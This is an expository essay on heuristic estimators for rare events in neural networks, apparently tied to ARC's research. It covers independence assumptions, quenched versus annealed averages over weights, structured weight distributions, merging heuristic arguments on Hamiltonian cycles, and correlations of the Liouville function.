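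Dependence of this kind would be hard to detect by whitening. For example, two features might each have mean 0 and variance 1 and exceed 3 on one input in a thousand. If they are independent, both exceed 3 on one input in a million. If half of their extreme values coincide, both exceed 3 on one input in 2,000, or 500 times as often. But these coincidences add only about 0.005 to the covariance, and the sampling error of a covariance measured from 65,536 inputs is about 0.004. Even measuring the covariance perfectly and removing it would leave most of the coincidences in place.

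### Independent components and sparse features

Whitening does not determine the rotation, so a program can use the data again to choose it. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as far from Gaussian as possible, because mixing independent variables brings them closer to a Gaussian. In the earlier example, X and Y had Laplace distributions with a fourth moment of 6. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate has a fourth moment of 4.5, closer to the Gaussian value of 3. A program that searched for the largest fourth moment would therefore recover X and Y. If the activations are Gaussian, every rotation of the whitened data has the same distribution, so ICA cannot choose among them.

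ICA recovers independent coordinates only if some linear change of coordinates produces them. None does for a = X and b = X² − 1, because every sample lies on a single curve, whereas two independent variables that each take a range of values would fill an area. ICA would still return the least Gaussian pair of directions, and someone who took the name "independent component analysis" literally might presume they were independent.

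In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to three language models with up to about two billion parameters, using a million activation vectors per layer. Standard ICA often failed to converge. In GPT-2 Small, it converged in only two of 12 layers, and their adjustments, which included scaling every activation vector to the same length, raised this to ten. The resulting directions were much less Gaussian than random ones. Liu and Han judged the directions by whether people could interpret them and whether they helped detect or change concepts in the model. Neither test shows that the coordinates along these directions are independent, at typical or extreme values.

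Sparse autoencoders are a more common way to find directions in activations. They learn a large set of features, usually more than the layer has neurons, and describe each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Their training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, but not independence. Liu and Han found that the directions learned by published sparse autoencoders are also less Gaussian than random ones, but more Gaussian than those from ICA.

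ARC's 2024 proposal includes a version of the sparse autoencoder for estimating rare events, called independent linear features. It models a layer's activations as a sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + ... + a_m v_m, where the v's are learned directions and the a's are random strengths presumed independent. ARC describes this as looking for a basis in which the presumption of independence approximately holds. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns from recorded activations, which are unlikely to include any from a catastrophic input. ARC's version instead fits each layer's features to the distribution that the previous layer's model predicts, so it can account for events missing from the recordings. It also calculates a bound on the error without sampling.

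ARC gave no separate test results for this method and said its experiments so far had not beaten importance sampling. Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu, and Liu and Han report no test of ICA directions or learned sparse features in an estimator of this kind.

ARC also notes that its version scores the fit by averaging over the modelled activations, so a feature improves the score mainly by describing typical behaviour. A feature that represented whether an action was lethal might be almost useless for describing ordinary inputs yet essential for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. ARC considers finding a score that would favour such a feature one of the main open questions for the approach.

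## Treating the weights as the random quantities

Activations are rarely independent, because the neurons in a layer share inputs, so the fourth view assumes that the weights are independent and derives the relations between activations from that. This assumption holds for a new network, because a random number generator drew each weight separately.

Treating the weights as random also avoids the problem of rotation at the start of training. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of independent Gaussian weights, so two people who describe the same random layer in different rotated coordinates are making the same assumption.

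### Quenched and annealed averages

Suppose two neurons receive the same input x, a list of n independent standard normal numbers. Their values before the activation function are h₁ = w₁·x and h₂ = w₂·x, where w₁ and w₂ are weight vectors of length 1. For fixed weights, the variance of h₁ − h₂ is the squared length of w₁ − w₂, which is 2 − 2w₁·w₂.

An average over inputs with the weights fixed is called quenched, a term from statistical physics. An annealed average is taken over the random weights as well. If w₁ and w₂ are independent with mean zero, then w₁·w₂ averages to zero and the annealed variance is 2.

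| Weights | Variance of h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|
| w₁ = w₂ | 0 |
| w₁ and w₂ perpendicular | 2 |
| w₁ = −w₂ | 4 |
| Average over independent, zero-mean weights | 2 |

Presuming that h₁ and h₂ are independent also gives 2, the sum of their variances. This is a good estimate for most random draws, because w₁·w₂ is typically about 1/√n in size, so at n = 256 the true variance usually differs from 2 by only about 0.125. But the estimate is bad for two neurons that training has made alike.

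Covariance propagation corrects the error by using the actual weights. If W is the matrix with rows w₁ and w₂, the covariance matrix of the two neurons is WWᵀ, which has ones on the diagonal and w₁·w₂ off the diagonal. The variance of h₁ − h₂ is 1 + 1 − 2w₁·w₂, which is 0 when the weights are equal and 4 when they are opposite. This step requires no assumption about how the weights arose.

Wu and colleagues' estimates are quenched, meaning that they hold the network's weights fixed. They use the random distribution of weights only to prove that the terms they drop are usually small. They contrast this with most of the theory of wide random networks, which fixes the input and studies how the output varies over random weights. Their guarantee covers only the average squared error over random networks, so up to 1% of these networks could have a squared error more than 100 times that average.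 A trained network could easily resemble these exceptions.

An annealed average can also be a poor estimate for ordinary random networks. The annealed average output of a random network is zero, because each last-layer weight is as likely to be negative as positive. But in a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and weights of variance 2/n, the quenched average output is typically about 0.8 above or below zero. Each hidden neuron has an average activation of about 0.56, and when these averages are multiplied by one fixed set of last-layer weights and summed, the positive and negative terms don't cancel exactly.

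For rare events, a few unusual draws of the weights can dominate the annealed average. Suppose that one network in a thousand has w₁ = −w₂ and the others have perpendicular weights. The probability that h₁ − h₂ exceeds 8 is about 8 × 10⁻⁹ in an ordinary network and 3 × 10⁻⁵ in an exceptional one. The annealed probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is five times too high for the ordinary networks and 800 times too low for the exceptional ones.

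### Using the same weights twice

Independent weights can still cause dependence when a computation uses them more than once. This happens whenever someone trains a network. Training needs the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. Backpropagation calculates the gradient by working from the output back to the input, multiplying by the transpose Wᵀ of each weight matrix W that the network used on the way forward.

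The gradient independence assumption is that Wᵀ in the backward pass is a random matrix independent of W. Taken literally, this is false because both matrices contain the same numbers. It is the same mistake as in mean propagation's treatment of z².

Theorists nevertheless used the assumption widely, and their results matched simulations. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) points out that the assumption was implicit in the 2018 paper that introduced the neural tangent kernel. For any two inputs, this kernel is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights. In the limit of large width, it determines how the network changes during training.

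Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, proved that the assumption gives the correct infinite-width kernel if the output-layer weights have mean zero, are independent of all other parameters, and appear nowhere else in the network. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) contains a second proof. These conditions do not restrict the hidden weight matrices, although the assumption is about them. Yang also calculated the kernel for a recurrent network, a transformer and a ReLU network with batch normalisation, and confirmed the results with simulations at widths from 64 to 8,192.

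Yang's counterexample is a network that fails the check because its output is a plain average. Its first hidden layer has n activations, all equal to 1, and the entries of W are independent Gaussians with variance 1/n. The next layer calculates h = Wx, where x is the list of ones, so each entry of h is a standard normal. The activation function squares each entry, and the output y is the average of the n squares.

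Working backwards, n times the gradient of y with respect to h is 2h. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives 2WᵀWx for the first hidden layer. If Wᵀ were independent of W, each entry of this vector would have mean 0 and variance 4. But entry α includes the sum

2 Σ_β W_βα²

which has n squares with an average of 1/n each, so the true mean is 2. In a wide network the variance is still about 4, so the mean square of each entry is about 8 where the assumption gives 4.

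If we replace the plain average with a weighted sum whose weights v_β are random with mean zero, the sum above becomes 2 Σ_β v_β W_βα². Its mean is zero because each term contains a single factor of v_β. The entries of W and Wᵀ are as closely related as before, but this no longer affects the mean.

The assumption can still give the right answer for a network that fails the check. According to *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019), it works with a plain average if the last activation function φ is odd, meaning that φ(−z) = −φ(z). In the counterexample, replacing the square with a general φ makes the mean of each gradient entry equal to the average of the second derivative φ″(z) over a standard normal z. This average is 2 for the square but 0 for an odd function, because φ″ is then odd too and its values at z and −z cancel.

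### Activation functions with zero mean

Even when a random network's weights are independent, whether its outputs on different inputs are close to independent depends on the activation function. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, show that the outputs of deep and sufficiently wide networks are close to independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average over a standard normal input is zero. Tanh meets this condition. ReLU has a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so it meets the condition only after we subtract that constant.

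Their proof fixes two inputs and follows the correlation k, over random weights, between a neuron's values on them. They scale the inputs and weights so that the variance stays at 1 in every layer. If the activation function σ has Hermite expansion Σ a_m He_m, then each layer changes the correlation from k to

C(k) = Σ_m a_m² m! kᵐ / E[σ(z)²]

The coefficients of this polynomial are never negative and sum to 1. The constant term comes from a₀, the mean of σ, so if a₀ is not zero, even uncorrelated inputs produce correlated values in the next layer. If a₀ is zero and σ is nonlinear, C(k) is closer to zero than k for every nonzero k strictly between −1 and 1, so the correlation shrinks at every layer.

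For two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives:

| Activation layers | ReLU | ReLU minus its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.23 |

With the plain ReLU, the correlation approaches 1, so a very deep random network gives almost the same output for every input of a given length. With the shifted ReLU, the correlation approaches 0, eventually falling by about 27% per layer.

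The theorem excludes inputs that are multiples of each other. For example, a tanh network without bias terms always gives opposite outputs for x and −x. The width also has to grow with the depth, exponentially for most activation functions. The proof assumes that terms of order 1/n² stay small.

The theorem is about fixed inputs and random weights, so it doesn't imply that two neurons in one network are independent over random inputs. But the same formula for C(k) shows how accurate the annealed estimate is for a typical network. Across random networks, the variance of the quenched average output equals the average covariance between the outputs on two separately drawn inputs. In high dimensions, two random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so k starts near 0. One ReLU layer raises it to 1/π (about 0.32), and four layers raise it to about 0.68.

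In a wide ReLU network with four hidden layers, the squared average output therefore makes up about 68% of the mean squared output. The annealed estimate is zero, so its squared error equals the whole squared average, about twice the squared error from running the network on a single random input and returning the result. With the shifted ReLU, k stays near 0, and zero is a good estimate for almost every wide network.

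### Dependence that grows with depth

Neurons within a layer can be dependent even when the weights are independent and the input is fixed. Given the previous layer's activations, the neurons are independent Gaussians, because each has its own row of weights. But they all have the same variance, which is proportional to the sum of the squared activations and so depends on the earlier weights. If that sum happens to be large, every neuron in the layer is likely to be large in magnitude. So two neurons z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated over random weights, but their squares are correlated.

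For ReLU networks we can calculate the effect exactly. With weights of variance 2/n and an input scaled so that z₁² and z₂² each average 1,

E[z₁²z₂²] = (1 + 5/n)ᴸ

after L hidden layers, whereas presuming independence gives 1. At width 256, the true value is 1.17 after eight layers and 6.9 after a hundred.

Hanin (2023) proved in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* that, for a class of activation functions including tanh, correlations of this kind grow in proportion to L/n to leading order in 1/n. Hanin calls this ratio the effective depth. A network of any depth can stay close to Gaussian if it is wide enough. These results average over weights, but the same ratio appears in the error that Wu and colleagues conjecture for their quenched estimates.

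### What training does to the weights

Training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other. When a network takes a gradient step on one training input, the change in the weight from neuron j to neuron i is proportional to the activation of j times the gradient at i. Every row of the weight matrix therefore changes along the same vector, the previous layer's activations.

In the two-neuron example, suppose w₁ and w₂ start out perpendicular, and training adds to both the same unit vector u, which is perpendicular to each. After we rescale the results to length 1, w₁·w₂ is 1/2, so the variance of h₁ − h₂ is 1, but the annealed estimate based on the original distribution is still 2.

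Covariance propagation would use the new weights and get 1. In deeper networks this isn't enough, because training can enlarge the higher cumulants that covariance propagation drops. ARC has studied this problem in networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training sets the second layer of weights and leaves the first layer random. The estimator has to be accurate for every possible second layer, but only on average over the first, so it can treat only the first layer's weights as random.

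ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work in this case, because the second layer may have been chosen so that high-order cumulants are the largest. Instead, it approximates the value entering the final activation function by a polynomial in the inputs. The advice contains the polynomial's coefficients in the Hermite basis. ARC believes an algorithm could learn these coefficients alongside training. The cumulants of the value are infinite sums of products of the coefficients. In 2025 ARC could approximate these sums by brute force if the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input, and was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme widths.

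### Advice as a new distribution of weights

For networks in which every layer is trained, ARC's idea is that the advice would supply a structured distribution, and the trained weights would be a typical draw from it. Wu and colleagues describe a similar idea, in which the weights have a random component and a structured component that training selected to reduce the loss.

For the two neurons above, such a distribution could be

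w_i = (u + g_i)/√2

where g₁ and g₂ are independent random unit vectors perpendicular to u. The advice consists of u and this formula. The average of w₁·w₂ is now 1/2 and the annealed variance of h₁ − h₂ is 1, which is correct for the trained pair. The estimate still presumes independence, but between g₁ and g₂ instead of w₁ and w₂. So treating the weights as random doesn't end the search for good variables, because someone still has to find u.

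ARC also thinks of the structured distribution as a compression of the weights. If a distribution gives an outcome probability p, an efficient code can record that outcome in about log₂(1/p) bits. For example, suppose a million weights are each +1 or −1, and 90% are +1. Recording them takes a million bits under a distribution that makes both signs equally likely. It takes about 469,000 bits under one that makes each weight +1 with probability 0.9, plus a few bits to state the 0.9. The second distribution also gives a better estimate of the sum of the weights, 800,000 instead of 0.

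According to *Algorithmic Statistics*, a useful distribution for any data should have a simple description, and the data should be a typical outcome of it. The distribution with equally likely signs is simple, but the weights are not typical of it. A distribution that always returns exactly these weights meets the second requirement but not the first, because describing it requires listing every weight.

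### Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a short loop can print it. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

ARC notes that any strange property of a network lowers the Kolmogorov complexity of its weights. Suppose only one in 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings of the weights has some property, and a short program can test for it. We can then describe a network with that property by its position in a list of the settings that pass the test, which takes about 100 fewer bits than describing the weights directly. But a program that used this description would have to search through the settings one by one, which is infeasible for even a few hundred bits of weights.

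Complexity alone also doesn't separate structure from noise, because the coin flips have the highest complexity and no structure. Sophistication is meant to measure only the structure. Informally, it is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set from which the string looks randomly drawn. The set for the coin flips is all strings of a million bits, and the set for the zeros contains only that one string. A short program can specify either set, so both strings have low sophistication. A string has high sophistication only if it takes a long program to describe its nonrandom structure.

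ARC's example of a network is AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself, without a training set of human games. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm could reproduce all of its weights, given the right random seed. The program describes the structure, and the seed determines which of many possible networks results. AlphaZero's weights are then a typical draw from the distribution produced by running the program with random seeds.

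An estimator could make little use of this description, because every draw requires a full training run. ARC therefore suggests supplementing the short program with a longer one that runs faster, then an even longer and faster one, and so on. The whole sequence of programs would be the advice. This proposal relies on versions of complexity and sophistication that limit how long a program may run. The time limit also avoids a problem with the unlimited versions, which no algorithm can compute.

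*Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (2026) independently hypothesises that trained weights have lower algorithmic complexity than random initial weights, and that methods for compressing networks work by exploiting this. Compression alone would not be enough for ARC's purposes, because an estimator must also be able to calculate average outputs from the compressed description.

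Finding the description from the finished weights may be impossible in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone obfuscated a network this way, studying its weights would not reveal its structure. ARC responds by watching training and recording each piece of structure as it appears. ARC suspects that this record may be much the same thing as a sequence of short programs, but says it doesn't fully understand the connection.

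### When the weights are the wrong variables

ARC also gives a reason why the proposal can't be quite right as stated. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose a network first computes a one-way function f of its weights θ, and the rest of its behaviour depends on f(θ). A network could do this by passing a constant through some of its layers, so the activations there depend only on the weights.

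f(θ) might have a simple structure even if θ looks completely random. For example, suppose the network uses f(θ) as the weight vectors of our two neurons, and the two vectors are equal for this particular θ. Then the variance of h₁ − h₂ is 0, but an estimator that treats θ as a random draw will estimate it to be about 2 if f scrambles its input thoroughly.

We could try to repair this with a distribution over only those θ for which f outputs two equal vectors. This distribution has a short description and θ is typical of it, but sampling from it may require inverting f, which is infeasible because f is a one-way function. Describing f(θ) itself is much easier, and ARC suggests that we may want to compress f(θ) instead of the weights. But then the advice has to specify which intermediate quantity to compress, and there is no longer a special reason to use the weights as the variables.

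Reusing weights causes a related problem, even in untrained networks. A recurrent network applies the same weight matrix at every time step, so the successive uses of that matrix aren't independent even if its entries are. ARC thinks interesting structure can arise by chance far more easily in random recurrent networks than in the random multilayer perceptrons it has studied, and expects the recurrent networks to be much harder to estimate.

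Nobody has yet shown that a structured weight distribution works for a fully trained network. Even some simple structured distributions are difficult. ARC can estimate the probability that a random unit vector has a non-negative dot product with each of k given vectors, if those k vectors are uniformly random. In 2025 it believed it could also handle vectors drawn from a Gaussian with one special direction, but it had no general solution for a Gaussian with an arbitrary covariance matrix. In 2026 ARC acknowledged that it did not fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into useful advice, and said that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

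*Returning to ARC*, an August 2026 post by ARC's executive director, describes the programme's two main bets. One is that good explanations exist for all computational phenomena, which the director thinks is very likely right. The other, which the director considers riskier, is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. The director puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50", and the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers at about 10%.

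## Letting arguments choose the variables, and whether that permits any answer

The fifth view lets whoever offers an argument choose its variables, instead of searching for variables that suit every problem. The estimator revises its default as arguments arrive. Heuristic estimators already take a set of arguments as input, and ARC kept that form in its later work. But the estimator then has to combine arguments about different variables into one number, and someone who can choose the variables freely may be able to get whatever answer they want.

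### Two valid estimates with opposite signs

Christiano and colleagues demonstrate merging on a problem about weighted directed graphs. Such a graph is a set of points, called vertices, with a number on the edge from each vertex to each other vertex. A Hamiltonian cycle follows edges through every vertex exactly once and returns to its start, and its weight is the product of the numbers on its edges. The task is to estimate the total weight of all such cycles. When some numbers are negative, even finding the sign of the total is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

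Take three vertices with these weights:

| | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 | | 3 | −1 |
| From 2 | 2 | | 0 |
| From 3 | 1 | 1 | |

There are only two cycles. The one that visits 1, 2, 3 has weight 3 × 0 × 1 = 0, and the one that visits 1, 3, 2 has weight −1 × 1 × 2 = −2, so the true total is −2.

The naive estimate uses only the average weight W of all the edges. A graph with n vertices has (n−1)! Hamiltonian cycles. If the weight of n random edges is uncorrelated with whether they form a cycle, the total should be

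S₀ = (n−1)! Wⁿ

Here W is 1, so S₀ is 2.

Now suppose someone points out that a cycle leaves each vertex exactly once. We can then average the outgoing edges of each vertex separately and multiply the averages:

S_out = (n−1)! ∏ (average weight of the edges leaving u), over all vertices u

The three averages are all 1, so S_out is also 2. Someone else points out that a cycle enters each vertex exactly once. The averages of the incoming edges are 3/2, 2 and −1/2, so the matching estimate S_in is 2 × (−3/2) = −3. (The paper's formula for incoming edges omits the division by n−1.) Both arguments are valid and use the same six numbers, but their estimates have opposite signs.

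### Merging them

Christiano and colleagues merge the two estimates by presuming independence again. Suppose for now that all the weights are positive, and that n edges are drawn at random, each with probability proportional to its weight. Let "out" be the event that exactly one drawn edge leaves each vertex, and "in" the event that exactly one enters each vertex. A Hamiltonian cycle requires both. S_out and S_in amount to calculating the exact probabilities of "out" and "in", respectively. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that both happen, so the merged estimate presumes they are independent.

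In practice, S_out/S₀ is the factor by which the outgoing edges change the naive estimate, and S_in/S₀ is the factor for the incoming edges. Applying both factors gives

S₀ × (S_out/S₀) × (S_in/S₀) = S_in · S_out / S₀

The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of (n−1)!. With three vertices and every weight equal to 1, the total is 2, but the printed formula gives 4.

The example needs one more step because of its negative weight, since an edge can't have a negative probability. Christiano and colleagues split each estimate into a part from positive products and a part from negative products, merge the parts separately, and subtract. The split is easy to calculate from a second version of the graph in which −1 becomes 1:

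| Estimate | With −1 changed to 1 | Original graph |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 4.74 | 2 |
| Outgoing edges | 4 | 2 |
| Incoming edges | 3 | −3 |
| Merged | 2.53 | −2.19 |
| True total | 2 | −2 |

The positive part is half the sum of the two numbers in a row, and the negative part is half their difference. The parts are 3 and 1 for outgoing edges, 0 and 3 for incoming edges, and 3.37 and 1.37 for the naive estimate. Merging gives a positive part of 0 × 3/3.37 = 0 and a negative part of 3 × 1/1.37 = 2.19, so the merged estimate is −2.19. No cycle can have positive weight, because every edge into vertex 3 is zero or negative. This is visible from the incoming edges but not from the outgoing ones, and the merged estimate reflects it because its positive part is also 0. In both versions of the graph, merging does better than either argument alone.

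Christiano and colleagues report that the merged estimate is much worse than the naive one for some natural kinds of graph, such as those with a few very heavy edges. Suppose the edge from 1 to 2 has weight 100 and the other five have weight 1. The true total, S_out and S_in all equal 101, but the merged estimate is 0.95.

The reason is that the random draws can pick the same edge more than once. With these weights they pick the heavy edge most of the time, and any repetition rules out both "out" and "in". The two events therefore tend to fail together. The remedy is to presume them independent only among draws with no repeated edge, which gives

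P(in and out) ≈ P(in) · P(out) / P(no repeats)

The paper's text says to multiply by the last probability, but its derivation divides by it. The probability of no repeats is 0.0052 for this graph and 0.556 for a graph with equal weights. To keep the estimate correct for equal weights, we multiply the merged estimate by the ratio 0.556/0.0052, or about 106, and get 101.

For large graphs, the probability of no repeats is hard to calculate. If an edge has a share p of the total weight, it appears at most once in n draws with probability (1−p)ⁿ + np(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹. Christiano and colleagues multiply these probabilities over all the edges, which again presumes independence. In the example this gives 91 instead of 101. They would replace the approximation if somebody found a better one. They report that the corrected estimate is typically much better than S_in or S_out alone, though they give no figures.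 The correction can still make a particular estimate worse. In the graph where −1 became 1, the exact version of the correction moves the estimate from 2.53 to 3.53, further from the true value of 2.

The variables in this example changed from single edges to the edges at each vertex, then to two events about random draws, then to the same events among draws without repeats. None of the later variables appear in the definition of the problem. But a person had to find a setting in which both arguments were about events whose probabilities could be multiplied, and the paper gives no general procedure for finding one. Christiano and colleagues say that pairs of arguments with no plausible merger would be a serious obstacle to their programme.

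### Independence once the cause is known

The correction for repeated edges is an instance of Terence Tao's advanced heuristic. If two events have an obvious link and nobody suspects any other, the heuristic presumes that they are independent once we know whatever causes the link. If the cause C can take several values c, the estimate is

P(A and B) ≈ Σ_c P(c) · P(A | c) · P(B | c)

where P(A | c) is the probability of A when C equals c. For the multiples of 4 and 6 in *steelmanning heuristic arguments*, C is whether the number is even, and the sum is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12.

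An estimate may need several such revisions. Christiano and colleagues estimate the probability that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has any solution in positive whole numbers, and then revise it as they notice more:

| What they take into account | Probability of a solution |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8% |
| There is no solution whose larger term on the left is 6⁴ | 2.3% |
| Solutions that are multiples of smaller ones aren't separate chances | 1.4% |
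| Fourth powers, and sums of two of them, are commoner at the low end of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

The last two rows use the advanced heuristic. Christiano and colleagues divide the numbers into groups, by size or by remainder, and presume independence only within each group. Both revisions raise the estimated probability of a solution, although the equation has none. Considering other divisors leads to similar revisions, some upward and some downward. Checking more small cases soon matters far more than these revisions and lowers the probability to about 0.01%.

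Number theorists sometimes state their choice of variables outright. The kernel of a whole number is the product of the different primes that divide it, so the kernel of 12 is 6. The abc conjecture says, roughly, that if a and b share no prime factor and a + b = c, then c is rarely much larger than the product of the three kernels. *A refinement of the abc conjecture* (Robert, Stewart and Tenenbaum, 2014) derives more precise versions from a single heuristic assumption, that the kernels of a, b and c are statistically independent whenever a and b share no factor. The numbers themselves can't be independent, because c is the sum of the other two. The paper specifies exactly which quantities it assumes are independent, so critics know which assumption to challenge.

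Anyone using Tao's rule has to judge which reasons for a correlation count as obvious and which quantity is the cause. A program would need rules for both judgements.

### An estimator that takes the list as an input

In *All of AidanGoth's Comments + Replies*, AidanGoth, a reader of the 2022 paper, proposed a general estimator of this kind. It takes variables X₁ to Xₙ, the distribution of each, and a set of proved facts about them. It replaces the variables with independent copies with the same distributions, conditions on the copies satisfying the facts, and returns the average of the target quantity. With no facts, it treats the variables as fully independent. For twin primes, one would start by treating "x is prime" and "x+2 is prime" as independent, then condition on the fact that x+2 is odd whenever x is prime.

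Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked how this estimator handles sums of squares and whether it is linear. AidanGoth answered that it is linear because it is an expectation, but that it requires assuming or proving each variable's distribution. Because it averages over one genuine distribution, it also can't estimate a square as negative, as cumulant propagation could. AidanGoth suspected that the idea was too good to be true, perhaps because something so general would be hard to implement. Eric Neyman's later theorem about circuits supports that suspicion, since no efficient program is likely to have this estimator's combination of properties.

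The estimation method also doesn't determine which variables to use. Suppose the list contains only "multiple of 4" and "multiple of 6". The estimated probability that a number is both is 1/24, and no fact about these two variables alone can correct it, because all four combinations of true and false occur. Somebody has to add "even" to the list, along with the facts that multiples of 4 and multiples of 6 are even.

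Even then, ordinary conditioning gives the wrong answer. The independent copies are true with probability 1/4, 1/6 and 1/2. Both facts hold in 13/16 of cases, and all three copies are true in 1/48, so the estimate is (1/48)/(13/16) = 1/39. That is further from 1/12 than the default was. Conditioning also lowers the estimate for "multiple of 4" on its own from 1/4, which we knew was right, to 2/13. This happens because conditioning gives more weight to cases where the copy of "multiple of 4" is false, since those cases can't violate "multiples of 4 are even".

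Maximum entropy gives the right answer in this example. If we require the three probabilities to stay at 1/4, 1/6 and 1/2 and the facts to hold, the distribution with the greatest entropy makes the first two events independent among even numbers and gives 1/12. But maximum entropy is still only a rule for using a list, and the answer depends on someone having thought to include evenness.

### The Liouville function

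ARC's 2026 overview of its research gives an example where the obvious list needs revision. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(12) = −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors. The task is to estimate the average of λ(i) over all i up to N = 2³⁰, about a billion.

ARC presumes that each value of λ is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and that different values are uncorrelated, so the default estimate is 0. If we calculate λ at some of the numbers, each value adds λ(i)/N to the estimate without changing what we expect the other values to be.

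Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2i) = −λ(i) for every i. ARC's sample number, 991,332,184, can be halved three times before it becomes odd, and its double lies outside the range. The values of λ at the number and its three halves alternate in sign and sum to zero. Learning λ(991,332,184) therefore should not change the estimate, but it does change ARC's, because ARC treats the values as uncorrelated.

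A better list starts from the odd numbers. Each odd number k starts a chain k, 2k, 4k and so on, and the values of λ along the chain cancel in pairs. The values up to N therefore sum to 0 if the chain has an even number of terms in that range, and to λ(k) if it has an odd number. About N/3 of the odd numbers have chains of odd length, so the total is a sum of N/3 unknown signs instead of N. The default is still 0, but the expected spread of the total falls from about 32,800 to 18,900.

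The same reasoning applies to every prime. Multiplying two numbers multiplies their values of λ, so the values at the primes determine all the rest. If we list only the primes and presume that each has a random sign, then λ(i) averages to 0 unless i is a perfect square, where it is always +1. There are 2¹⁵ squares up to 2³⁰, so the default for the total is now 32,768 instead of 0.

This longer chain of reasoning doesn't give a better estimate. For N = 20, the estimate from the list of primes is 4, from the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, but the true total is −4. The estimate ignores the fact that λ equals −1 at every prime by definition. Adding that fact fixes every sign, so we would be calculating the total rather than estimating it. To make an estimate, we have to stop adding known facts somewhere between assuming that all values are unrelated and using the full definition, and where we stop can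 change the answer.

### What the Riemann hypothesis implies

ARC remarks that λ had not been proved uncorrelated, but that this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) records that two independent proof-checking programs accepted the complete proof.

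According to *Ergodicity of the Liouville system implies the Chowla conjecture* (2017), the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that λ(1) + ... + λ(n) grows more slowly than n^α for every α above 1/2. A sum of random signs would behave in the same way. If the hypothesis is true, ARC's default estimate of 0 for the average is very accurate when N is large.

The square of the total is N plus the sum of λ(i)λ(j) over all ordered pairs of different numbers, so the bound on the total forces the average of λ(i)λ(j) over those roughly N² pairs to be nearly zero. ARC's remark is right as a claim about that overall average. But the values can still be strongly correlated for particular kinds of pair, as they are for i and 2i.

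Mathematicians treat the relation between values as a separate problem. *Higher uniformity of bounded multiplicative functions* presents the Riemann hypothesis alongside Chowla's conjecture, which says that λ(n) is uncorrelated with its values at fixed distances, such as λ(n+1) and λ(n+2). Only about N of the N² pairs are neighbours, so a bound on the total can't determine how neighbours are related. Tao (2016), in *The logarithmically averaged Chowla and Elliott conjectures for two-point correlations*, states the two-point version for pairs a₁n + b₁ and a₂n + b₂ where a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ is not zero. The pair n and 2n fails this condition, so the conjecture excludes it, while ARC's list has no such exception.

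*Dynamical generalizations of the two-point Chowla conjecture* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since proved the case of two values. The conjecture remains open for three or more, according to *Improved bounds for the binary Chowla conjecture* (2026). ARC's broader hope is that a better argument exists whenever a simple one fails. That hope doesn't depend on how much of the conjecture has been proved, and the identity λ(2i) = −λ(i) is the start of a better argument.

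### Conditioning on any true fact

A sceptic can accept every example so far and still object that the method permits any answer. If we can choose different variables and facts to condition on for each argument, someone who wants a particular answer can look for facts that produce it. This is the same problem as in Bertrand's paradox, except that the answer depends on the choice of argument instead of the choice of coordinates.

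Christiano and colleagues raise this objection themselves, about Harald Cramér's well-known model of the primes, which replaces them with a random set that includes each number x independently with probability 1/ln x. The model supports many conjectures, but it needs corrections, such as one for evenness. An obvious way to add them is to let an argument prove any property of the primes, and then treat the primes as a random set with that property. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that this rule makes it trivial to reach any conclusion. They don't explain how, but a case is easy to construct.

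Suppose we want to conclude that there are no twin primes between 10,000 and 11,000. Cramér's model predicts about 12 pairs there, so it gives this claim a probability of about one in 100,000. We can condition the model on the property that a set of numbers either has no twin pairs in that range or has exactly 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on up to 97 as its members up to 100. It is trivial to prove that the real primes have this property, because they meet the second condition. But a random set meets the second condition with a probability of only about 10⁻²³, so nearly all random sets with the property have it because they meet the first. Conditioning therefore raises the model's probability that there are no twin primes in the range to almost 1, although 10,007 and 10,009 are a pair.

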